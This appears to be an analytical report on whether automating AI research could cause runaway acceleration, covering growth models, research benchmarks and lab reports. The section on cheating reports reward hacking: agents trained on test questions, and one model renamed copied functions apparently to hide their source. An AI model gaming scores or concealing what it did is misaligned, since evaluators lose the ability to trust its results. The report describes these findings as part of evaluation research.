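This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer architecture. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science and points out that if AI does a share s of the work, even infinitely powerful AI can't push the speed-up above 1/(1 − s). That limit is 5 if AI does 80% of the work and 100 if it does 99%. At 99%, AI that works 50 times as fast speeds up the project about 34 times. With the same AI, going from 80% to 99% makes the project about seven times as fast, though AI's share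 of the work grows by less than a quarter.

The formula assumes that a project always needs its tasks in the same proportions, but real research is often more flexible. If AI makes experiments very cheap, for example, researchers can run fifty rough ones instead of carefully choosing one. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how much people change the mix of two inputs when one becomes cheaper relative to the other. At an elasticity of 0, the mix never changes and Amdahl's law applies. At an elasticity of 1, people use 1% more of an input, relative to the other, for each 1% fall in its relative cost. The speed-up is then m^s, which is about 23 when AI does 80% of the work, compared with 4.6 under Amdahl's law.

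One formula covers both cases and the values in between: ((1 − s) + s × m^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1)). The table gives the speed-up when AI does its share 50 times as fast.

| AI's share of the work | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| 80% | 4.6 | 10 | 23 |
| 95% | 14 | 29 | 41 |
| 99% | 34 | 44 | 48 |

The elasticity matters a great deal when AI does 80% of the work, but hardly matters once AI does almost all of it. If the elasticity is below 1, the share of work left to humans also limits how fast research can go, however fast the AI becomes. For example, with an elasticity of 0.5 and AI doing 80% of the work, research can go at most 25 times as fast. There is no such limit when the elasticity is 1.

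In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) finds that three quantities determine how much AI can accelerate any field, from cancer treatment to software design: the share of tasks AI does, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks.

### When people keep a fixed share of the research

For the loop to keep going, each improvement in AI has to raise research effort enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and even a large speed-up may not do this. We can check when this happens by returning to the worked example from Chan and colleagues. In that example, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. We assume AI's speed at its share of the work grows in proportion to software quality, A.

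With an elasticity of 1, research effort then grows as A^s, and the growth rate of software becomes:

growth rate = c × A^(sλ − β)

Progress accelerates by itself if s × r is above 1, where s is the share of the research that AI does. With an r of 1.39, AI has to do more than 72% of the research, and people could do the rest forever. With an r of 1.2, AI has to do more than 83%.

This explosion would be slow, however. If AI did 80% of the research, each doubling of software quality would raise the growth rate by about 8%, compared with 31% under full automation. If the first doubling again took 4.5 months, progress would take about four and a half years, rather than 17 months, to become ten times as fast, and software would have to improve a billionfold to reach that point.

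With an elasticity of 0.5, the loop fails even though AI still does 80% of the research. Progress speeds up at first, but it peaks at about 5% above its starting pace, when software is 2.4 times as good. After that, the human part of the work increasingly holds research back. By the time software is 50 times as good, research effort has grown tenfold, but ideas are so much harder to find that progress is half as fast as it was at the start.

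So when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the loop continues only if AI's share of the work keeps rising toward 100%, though it never has to reach it. Halving the human share doubles the ceiling on research speed if σ is 0 and quadruples it if σ is 0.5. In this example, progress keeps accelerating in the long run if each doubling of software quality cuts the human share by more than 22% with σ at 0.5, or by more than 39% with σ at 0. At the 22% rate, people who began with a fifth of the research would have about 2% of it left after nine doublings.

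### How fast automation has to advance

In 2023 Tom Davidson built a model of AI takeoff around this gradual rise in AI's share. It covers the period from when AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks to when it can do all of them. The model is "compute-centric" because the tasks AI can do depend on the compute used to train it, adjusted for better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an early formal model of takeoff.

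Most of the acceleration on such a path comes near the end. With an elasticity of 0.5, AI that does a fifth of the tasks makes research at most 1.6 times as fast, however quickly the AI does them. But the path ends at roughly human-level AI, so even a late acceleration would begin before then.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) considers several fields of research that help one another. For example, better software speeds up chip design, and better chips speed up software research. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

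Progress in software and chips can accelerate when both fields improve together, even if neither could accelerate alone. As an invented example, suppose that a 1% improvement in software increases yearly software progress by 0.6% and yearly chip progress by 0.5%, and that a 1% improvement in chips increases yearly chip progress by 0.6% and yearly software progress by 0.5%. Neither field can accelerate alone, because a 1% improvement in it would have to increase its own yearly progress by more than 1%. If both improve by 1%, however, yearly progress in each increases by 1.1%, so both accelerate.

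In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and only 5% automation of other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation advances fast enough. If the model is right, this is good evidence that an explosion could begin while most of the economy still depends on people. It is weaker evidence about partly automated AI research, because the simulation assumes that AI does all the software research.

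The working paper first appeared in April 2026. Chan and colleagues cite a July version and take it to show only that fast automation of software and hardware research could "in principle" set off an explosion despite bottlenecks. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. The economic loop also needs new chips and buildings, which take time and may meet opposition. In the United States, at least 20 data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

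Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation, drops the assumption of full automation in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In his model, software progress can accelerate by itself even if people always keep some of the tasks in AI research. For this to happen, AI must take over more of those tasks quickly enough and also become more efficient. Without efficiency gains, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

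Tadepalli estimates both rates from data. There is no public list of the AI research tasks that AI can do, so he uses METR's time horizons instead. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more compute.

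On these figures, better software alone shrinks the human-only share by about 69% a year. With an elasticity of 0.61, his central value, the share would need to shrink by only about 29% a year for progress to accelerate. Even with an elasticity of 0, which requires 58% a year, his central figures would be high enough. Efficiency exceeds its threshold by much less. It improves about 2.5-fold a year and needs to improve about 2.4-fold, because laboratories have been adding research staff at that rate.

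Tadepalli then did 200,000 runs, varying all his inputs at random within plausible ranges. Of these, 49% led to an explosion in software progress. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the runs. None of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

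The estimate of AI's growing share is probably too optimistic. If AI lacks judgement, a task's length is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Choosing between two research directions may take an experienced scientist an hour, but AI might still fail at it after mastering month-long programming jobs. If AI research includes many short, hard decisions like this, the human share could shrink quickly for years and then stop shrinking.

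### Whether more researchers need more chips

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments, which could limit progress even if AI did all the human work. Whether it does depends on how far extra research labour can make up for a fixed number of chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this elasticity with their data from four laboratories, using changes in the price of compute relative to labour. If a laboratory uses far more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper, the two are probably good substitutes, but if the ratio stays much the same, the laboratory probably needs both.

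Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of this calculation. In the first, they used total research compute and found that labour and compute are strong substitutes, which would allow a large AI workforce to keep making progress on a fixed stock of chips. In the second, they accounted for realistic experiments needing more compute as frontier models grow. They then found an elasticity of substitution close to 0, which means that extra researchers would achieve little without extra chips.

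The two versions can disagree because one counts experiments of a fixed size and the other counts experiments at the scale of the largest model. Suppose a laboratory has 100 times as much research compute as it had a few years ago, but its largest model also takes 100 times as much compute to train. It can now run 100 times as many experiments of the old size, but no more full-scale experiments than before. The first count suggests that the laboratory responded to cheaper compute by using much more of it, and the second suggests that it hardly responded.

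Better algorithms don't solve the problem in the second version. If they halve the compute a model needs, the laboratory can run twice as many of its old experiments. But it can also train a frontier model twice as large on the same chips, and the useful experiments then double in size too. Chan and colleagues conclude that, if experiments must grow with frontier models, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion.

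Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow. Researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones, and AI might get better at this. But the Transformer's advantage over older networks grows with scale, so small experiments can understate an idea's value. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. Experiments are clearly valuable, but a laboratory might also run many of them because chips are easier to buy than good judgement, so this split doesn't settle the question.

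Cunningham and colleagues call the findings of Whitfill and Wu inconclusive and suggest a more direct test. A laboratory could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress. Using AI agents instead of staff would make the test cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask managers to estimate how much faster their teams would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

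### Work that can't all happen at once

Waiting time limits the speed-up in much the same way as work that still needs humans. Suppose it takes a year to develop a new model, including three months of training. If AI did everything else instantly, a new model would still take three months, so new models would arrive only four times as often. More efficient training and improvements to finished models could shorten the time between generations further, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear by how much.

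Adding more AI researchers may not help much with the rest of the work either, because some steps must wait for the results of others. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) therefore adds a quantity he calls parallelization technology to the growth model. It covers everything that allows more researchers to work usefully at the same time, such as better simulations or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Effective research effort is then limited by whichever is scarcer, the number of researchers or the ability to use them all at once.

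What happens after full automation depends on how quickly this ability improves. If it improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual models still apply. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely, so even an r well above 1 would not guarantee an explosion.

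A new copy of an AI researcher starts with everything the other copies know, whereas a person needs years of training. Copies can also share code and results immediately. Trammell thinks the switch from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

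He still thinks automation will probably lead to a technological explosion, but he argues that the usual case for one is incomplete, especially when people use it to predict a date. Researchers could test the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and seeing at what point additional agents mostly repeat one another's work.

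### Measuring the loop without counting tasks

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to decide how much of AI research is automated. They ask how much each improvement in AI raises research output, and whether that is enough to produce the next improvement. Acceleration can be self-sustaining while people still do part of the research. The authors express the condition for it as a product of three quantities:

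return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

The return to research is the same kind of ratio as r, but its inputs include compute as well as staff. In the version of the paper dated 15 September 2026, algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both grow about threefold a year, so the return is 1. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Judging by past models, each additional point on the index takes roughly 15% more effective compute. Without more chips, that 15% has to come from better algorithms, which takes 15% more research effort when the return is 1. The loop therefore sustains itself if each new point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

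Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The authors then estimate how much productivity has actually risen per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching it would have taken a roughly tenfold gain over the same range.

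The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from the staff's own estimates. If the true gain were twofold, each point would bring only about 4%. Total research effort also rises by less than people's productivity does, since research depends on compute as well. In addition, the calculation pairs the scores of Claude Opus 4.8 with a survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview. These are good reasons to think the loop was not sustaining itself on average over this period.

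But the average may be much lower than the latest gain. If the first eight of the 16 points had brought no improvement in productivity and the last eight had brought all of it, the gain over the last eight would be 19% per point, well above the threshold, even though the average was 9%. Cunningham and colleagues say there is ample evidence that the gain per point has been increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues, relying on this analysis, think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

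The threshold could also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting everything from training to the software around a model. If so, and if research inputs still grow threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which the 9% estimate would exceed. Another estimate they list, 2.5-fold growth a year, would raise the threshold to about 18%.

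Growth in research inputs is just as uncertain. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI coding is now a large part of research spending, inputs may be growing much faster than threefold a year. Unless progress has sped up equally, the return on research inputs is lower, and more of AI research must be automated before progress accelerates by itself.

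The sign of the result therefore depends on numbers that only the laboratories have. The authors most want to know how fast algorithms improve inside them, how laboratories divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. In a July research note published by METR (2026), two of the authors had already called the calibration "very loose". They wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming.

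### An acceleration that leaves other abilities behind

A self-sustaining loop could also stop early if AI improves only part of what makes a better model. Suppose two processes each use half of a laboratory's training compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process comes to need almost no compute, the other still needs as much as before, so overall efficiency can't more than double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" and think they are most likely where results are easy to check. It is easier to check whether a change makes a model run faster than whether a new kind of network is better, which may take a large training run to test.

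Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could therefore improve rapidly at programming, mathematics and training models while improving slowly at work that is harder to check or has little data. They consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all abilities.

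In that case, an acceleration could begin well before human-level AI and still fail to produce it. The feedback-first route leads to AGI only if progress spreads to abilities the loop doesn't need. That could happen if a narrow system, while trying to improve its benchmark scores, discovered how to make models learn efficiently from new experience. Otherwise, people might have to develop the missing abilities themselves, with help from very capable automated programmers.

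## Tests of AI systems on AI research and on improving themselves

Researchers can also test directly which parts of AI research an AI system can do. They give it a task from the field with limited time and computing power, then compare its result with what experts achieve. A good result is less impressive if people supplied the goal, the scoring and most of the method. It is evidence for an intelligence explosion only if it helps the AI make further improvements.

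### Tasks with a clear score

Research tasks are easiest to test when a computer can score them. RE-Bench (2024) consists of seven such problems in machine-learning engineering. Its designers wanted to compare AI agents with human experts under time limits, according to the overview *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The time limit can affect who wins, because an agent can try dozens of small changes while an expert is still reading the code, but an expert with several days may find a better approach.

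*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) set a task closer to an AI laboratory's own work. Each agent received a small language model fresh from pre-training, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. The agent had to post-train the model to do well on the benchmark, without any starting code, data or advice on method. The test used four such models and seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, science, programming, tool use, creative writing and health advice.

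In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the raw models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The official versions, which the models' developers had post-trained, scored 51.1%. The agent's gain is less impressive because the raw models scored 18.1% without any training when they were first shown a few worked examples. Raw models often fail because they answer in the wrong format. Rank and colleagues therefore expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, but think that getting past 50% will probably take reinforcement learning, imitation of stronger models or new methods.

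Agents beat the official versions in a few cases. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on tool use, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But Google's team had to make a model that was good at many things, while the agent only had to raise one score. The result shows that an agent can beat experts at a narrow target with far less compute, but not that it could replace the team.

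Claude Opus 4.5's results stopped improving after about five of the ten hours allowed, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max's improved throughout. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped before the tenth hour. Nearly all the agents relied on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They improved their data and settings from one attempt to the next but rarely tried a different kind of training.

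Newer agents do better. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) includes results for one of the four raw models, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol raised that model's average score from 4.5% to 36.5%, closing 79% of the gap to the official version's 44.8%. These figures aren't comparable with the March averages, which cover all four models. GPT-5.6 Sol's version beat the official one on tool use, with 93.5% against 84%, but scored only 13.6% on creative writing, against 49.2%. Claude Opus 4.8's version was much better at writing and much worse at tool use, so neither agent matched the developers in every area.

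Anthropic has repeated another test with each new model. The company gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

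This is a very large improvement in 11 months, but the comparison with people is incomplete because Anthropic doesn't say how far an expert would get in a month. The figure also depends on how inefficient the original code was. A 52-fold speed-up would shorten a three-month training run to less than two days, but experts have already spent years making the code for such runs faster, so Claude would presumably find much less to improve there. The test measures skill at one step of research and doesn't show how much sooner the next model will arrive.

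### Longer projects that still have a score

In 2026 Anthropic gave its agents problems in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes an experiment on training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI more capable than themselves.

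They measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

(score of the strong model − score of the weak teacher) / (best possible score − score of the weak teacher)

The best possible score here is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. For example, if the teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% recovers half of the gap.

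Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem at once. Each copy proposed a method, wrote the code, trained the strong model and sent its predictions to a server that returned a score. The copy then posted what it had learned to a shared forum and tried again. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the copies had recovered 0.97 of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting four known methods and recovered 0.23 of it.

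However, the agents had a lot of help from people. They chose the problem, the models, the data and the score, and allowed the agents unlimited attempts. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that the problem was unusually well suited to automation because it had a single objective measure of success.

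The methods also didn't always work elsewhere. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, while the second best helped with mathematics but made programming worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved performance by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect their trial was too simple. Even so, the agents' gains on a small test model did not feed back into a clear improvement in Anthropic's own models.

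*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten common faults in AI behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, and each training attempt had to finish in about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents reduced all ten faults, and the improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

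For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, whereas the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result does show that about 150 cheap attempts can beat a single expert guess. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

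Surprisingly, human ideas didn't help the agents. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and both groups did about equally well. Different starting directions had helped a lot in April, but the August agents used a newer model and began with a shared survey of the literature, which may have given them enough directions of their own.

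### Whole research papers

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that produces complete research papers, which have no score to show whether the next draft is better. The system proposes ideas and discards those too similar to published work. It then writes the code and runs experiments, building on the most promising version at each stage. Finally, it writes the paper and reviews it.

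The researchers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper received an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's usual threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell below the threshold. The researchers then withdrew the top-scoring paper, as planned.

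No one edited the three papers, but people chose which ideas and outputs to continue with at each stage. The workshop also had a much lower standard than the main conference, accepting 70% of submissions compared with 32%, and the researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the conference. The successful paper reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about ideas that had failed. So the experiment showed that a system could carry a project from idea to finished paper with some human selection, but the result was modest.

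Kirgis and colleagues think peer review is a poor test of research ability. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that were accepted, although Lu and colleagues reported all three of their results.

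Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave AI agents the main research question from each of two unpublished papers, then asked people who had written the papers to grade the results. One question was how to control the "personas" that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and additional money for chips.

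Both papers clearly failed, with the graders giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of one to six. The agents had done all the engineering, including surveying the literature, repairing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the researchers Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors at this stage, but they didn't. Both graders also said the agents' first ideas resembled their own.

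The agents went wrong in deciding what to do next. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches in the first 14 hours, dropped them all and spent the remaining days writing a paper that argued that a detector was impossible. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

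More feedback would probably not have fixed these papers. The agents repeatedly asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and those systems raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. A good researcher might have started again, but the agents added qualifications and narrowed their claims. In the alignment experiments, by contrast, each agent could try another method within hours and see at once whether the score had risen.

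Kirgis and colleagues describe several weaknesses in their study. It covers only two papers. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The original authors spent months on their research, while the agents had six days. People fixed a software fault during the runs, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, so the agents weren't entirely on their own. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced the design.

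The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software to check whether their choice of model and software explained the failure. This agent found better data, but its experiments were still too small and it made no original contribution. It also spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The researchers couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

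The rejections seem sound, since the human graders and most of the AI reviewers found similar faults. Their implications for AI progress are less clear. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on research like this and how much consists of raising well-defined scores, something agents already do well.

### Programs that improve programs

The tests so far measure whether AI can improve another model or answer a research question. Other systems run a loop in which each improvement builds on the last.

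AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for better algorithms. People choose the problem and provide a program that scores proposed solutions. A language model suggests changes to existing solutions, and the program scores the results. The search keeps promising versions, which the model then changes further. Kirgis and colleagues list improvements on mathematical and computing tasks among AlphaEvolve's reported results, and Rank and colleagues consider some of its results genuine discoveries.

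AlphaEvolve improves solutions to problems, but it doesn't automatically improve itself. Its discoveries contribute to AI progress only if people choose a problem that matters for building AI, such as making training faster, and then use the solution. Even then, AlphaEvolve itself improves only when someone gives it a better language model or more computing power.

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to self-improvement because it uses a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The system tests each new version on two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and uses the scores to decide whether to keep it in an archive. Later rounds can start from different versions in the archive, so the search can return to an earlier design if one line of changes stops working.

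Rewriting an agent is a programming task, so a change that makes the agent a better programmer may also make its next change better. But the agent can rewrite only the software around its language model, not the model itself. Kirgis and colleagues point out that parts of the search process also stay fixed. Eurisko could alter its own methods too, so that ability alone doesn't guarantee that the gains will continue. Better software can bring out abilities that a model already has, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed, but those abilities limit how much the agent can improve this way.

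Kirgis and colleagues tried one round of this kind of improvement in their study. After their first trial runs, they gave the logs to Claude Fable 5 and asked it to improve the agent's instructions and software to prevent the same failures. The model showed the same poor judgement in making these repairs as the agent had shown in its research. It made broad changes based on single examples and replaced one rule with another, and the underlying problems remained.

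A loop can also change the model itself. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate large numbers of post-training tasks, record how agents carry them out and train an agent's underlying model on the records. The model itself then learns how to train models. To complete the loop, it would have to train a better version of itself, which would then do the same. Each round would also need new tasks hard enough for the model to learn from.

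In the experiment that comes closest to an AI building its own successor, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. After training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a test covering ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%.

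This is an impressive result for a weaker model working on a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not invent training methods, and people had chosen the ten faults and the test. It also improved Opus 4.8's behavior rather than its ability to do research. For the loop to continue, Sonnet 5's work would have to make the improved model better than Sonnet 5 at the same job.

### Cheating and the judgement on GPT-5.6 Sol

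All of these loops depend on the score, and agents often find ways to raise it without doing the intended work. In PostTrainBench, several agents trained their models on the test questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and also the most flagged cases, 12 in 84 runs. In one case it renamed functions it had copied from the test, apparently to hide where they came from. In the April alignment experiment, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher.

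Researchers can catch much of this cheating. Chen and colleagues found it in 2.4% of the August agents' attempts, and most of those attempts only resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. If nobody checks, the loop may raise scores without improving the AI. But any checking that people have to do takes time, and it could become part of the human work that limits how fast the loop can run.

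Cheating also makes AI systems harder to evaluate. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

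METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Because the time horizon was so uncertain, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results from OpenAI, which suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. The judgement is reasonable and consistent with the failed research project that Kirgis and colleagues ran with the same model. But METR inferred this from the model's general ability and did not test whether it could run a laboratory. The judgement also doesn't cover the later GPT-6 Astra.

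It also leaves open whether a partly automated laboratory could speed up a great deal. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised another company, Anthropic, for an argument that missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

### Is research judgement just general intelligence?

AI agents now do very well when they are given a goal and can easily check their progress. They do much worse when they have to decide which question is worth asking, whether a result is convincing or when to abandon a plan. If these decisions require general intelligence, AI may have to come close to human level before it can do research without people, which would make the direct route more likely.

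Many of the failures that Kirgis and colleagues saw have little to do with AI research. The agents lost track of time, forgot instructions and kept going with plans that weren't working, which would also make a lawyer or a project manager do badly. Kirgis and colleagues connect the failures to Epoch AI's board-game results and to models' trouble noticing false premises in questions. An AI system that overcame these weaknesses would probably also become better at many other jobs.

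Laboratories might still be able to train judgement for AI research alone. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts as a training signal. Their study can't show whether the reviewers are that good, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate. Lu and colleagues tested their automated reviewer on real conference papers from 2025. It was about as accurate overall as human reviewers, but it accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected. In an earlier NeurIPS experiment, the equivalent figure for human reviewers was 17%. An AI trained to satisfy such a reviewer could learn to write papers that only look acceptable.

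There is some evidence that AI models' research judgement is improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments from its researchers' work with Claude when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed different models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It chose the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, these results don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The improvement over five months is better evidence, though it relies on Claude as the judge.

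AI may also need less judgement than people do. Anthropic suggests that agents with poor research taste, meaning a poor sense of which ideas will work, could make up for it by trying a huge number of ideas. The August experiment supports this for problems where an attempt takes half an hour. Trying that many ideas would be much harder if each experiment used a large share of a laboratory's chips for weeks. Even in alignment research, Chen and colleagues expect slower progress when a fault appears only after days of work, because agents can then try far fewer ideas.

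So the weakness looks largely general, though overcoming it would not by itself bring AI to human level in the demanding sense. If AI research as a whole depends on that kind of judgement, full automation will probably come late on the way to human-level AI, and any explosion that requires full automation would begin only shortly before human-level AI or after it. An earlier start is more plausible if most progress comes from work that agents can score and repeat cheaply. Anthropic argues that most progress does come from such work, because ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart and most advances in between come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

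## What AI laboratories report about automation of their own research

Success on a prepared task doesn't show how much sooner the next model will arrive. Anthropic accepts this in *When AI builds itself* and argues that direct evidence has to come from inside AI companies, which have published a good deal of it since June 2026. The feedback-first route requires AI both to do research work and to speed up the research. Most of the companies' figures measure how much of the work AI does, and very few measure whether results come faster.

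People disagreed about this kind of evidence before most of the figures existed. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by the Georgetown University research centre CSET on a workshop it held in July 2025, notes that some observers took the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

### How much of the code AI writes

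Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company accepted into its shared codebase in May 2026. In September, Claude wrote more than 90% of "contributions" to the codebase, according to the company's filing for a stock-market listing, as summarised in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI wrote 50% of Google's new code early in the year.

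These percentages may not measure the same thing. Anthropic doesn't define "contribution" in its prospectus, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, so the word could mean one line or a whole set of changes. The company also doesn't explain how much of Claude's code goes into use without a person editing it. It tells investors that several of its operating metrics haven't been verified by a third party. It also benefits from a high figure, because it sells the coding agent that writes the code.

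The share of code written by AI becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. Anthropic reports that its average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of that code, the average engineer would be writing the rest, which is about 4.5 times an engineer's entire daily output in 2024. That is hard to believe, since engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work. Either Claude's share is much closer to 100%, or the two figures measure different things.

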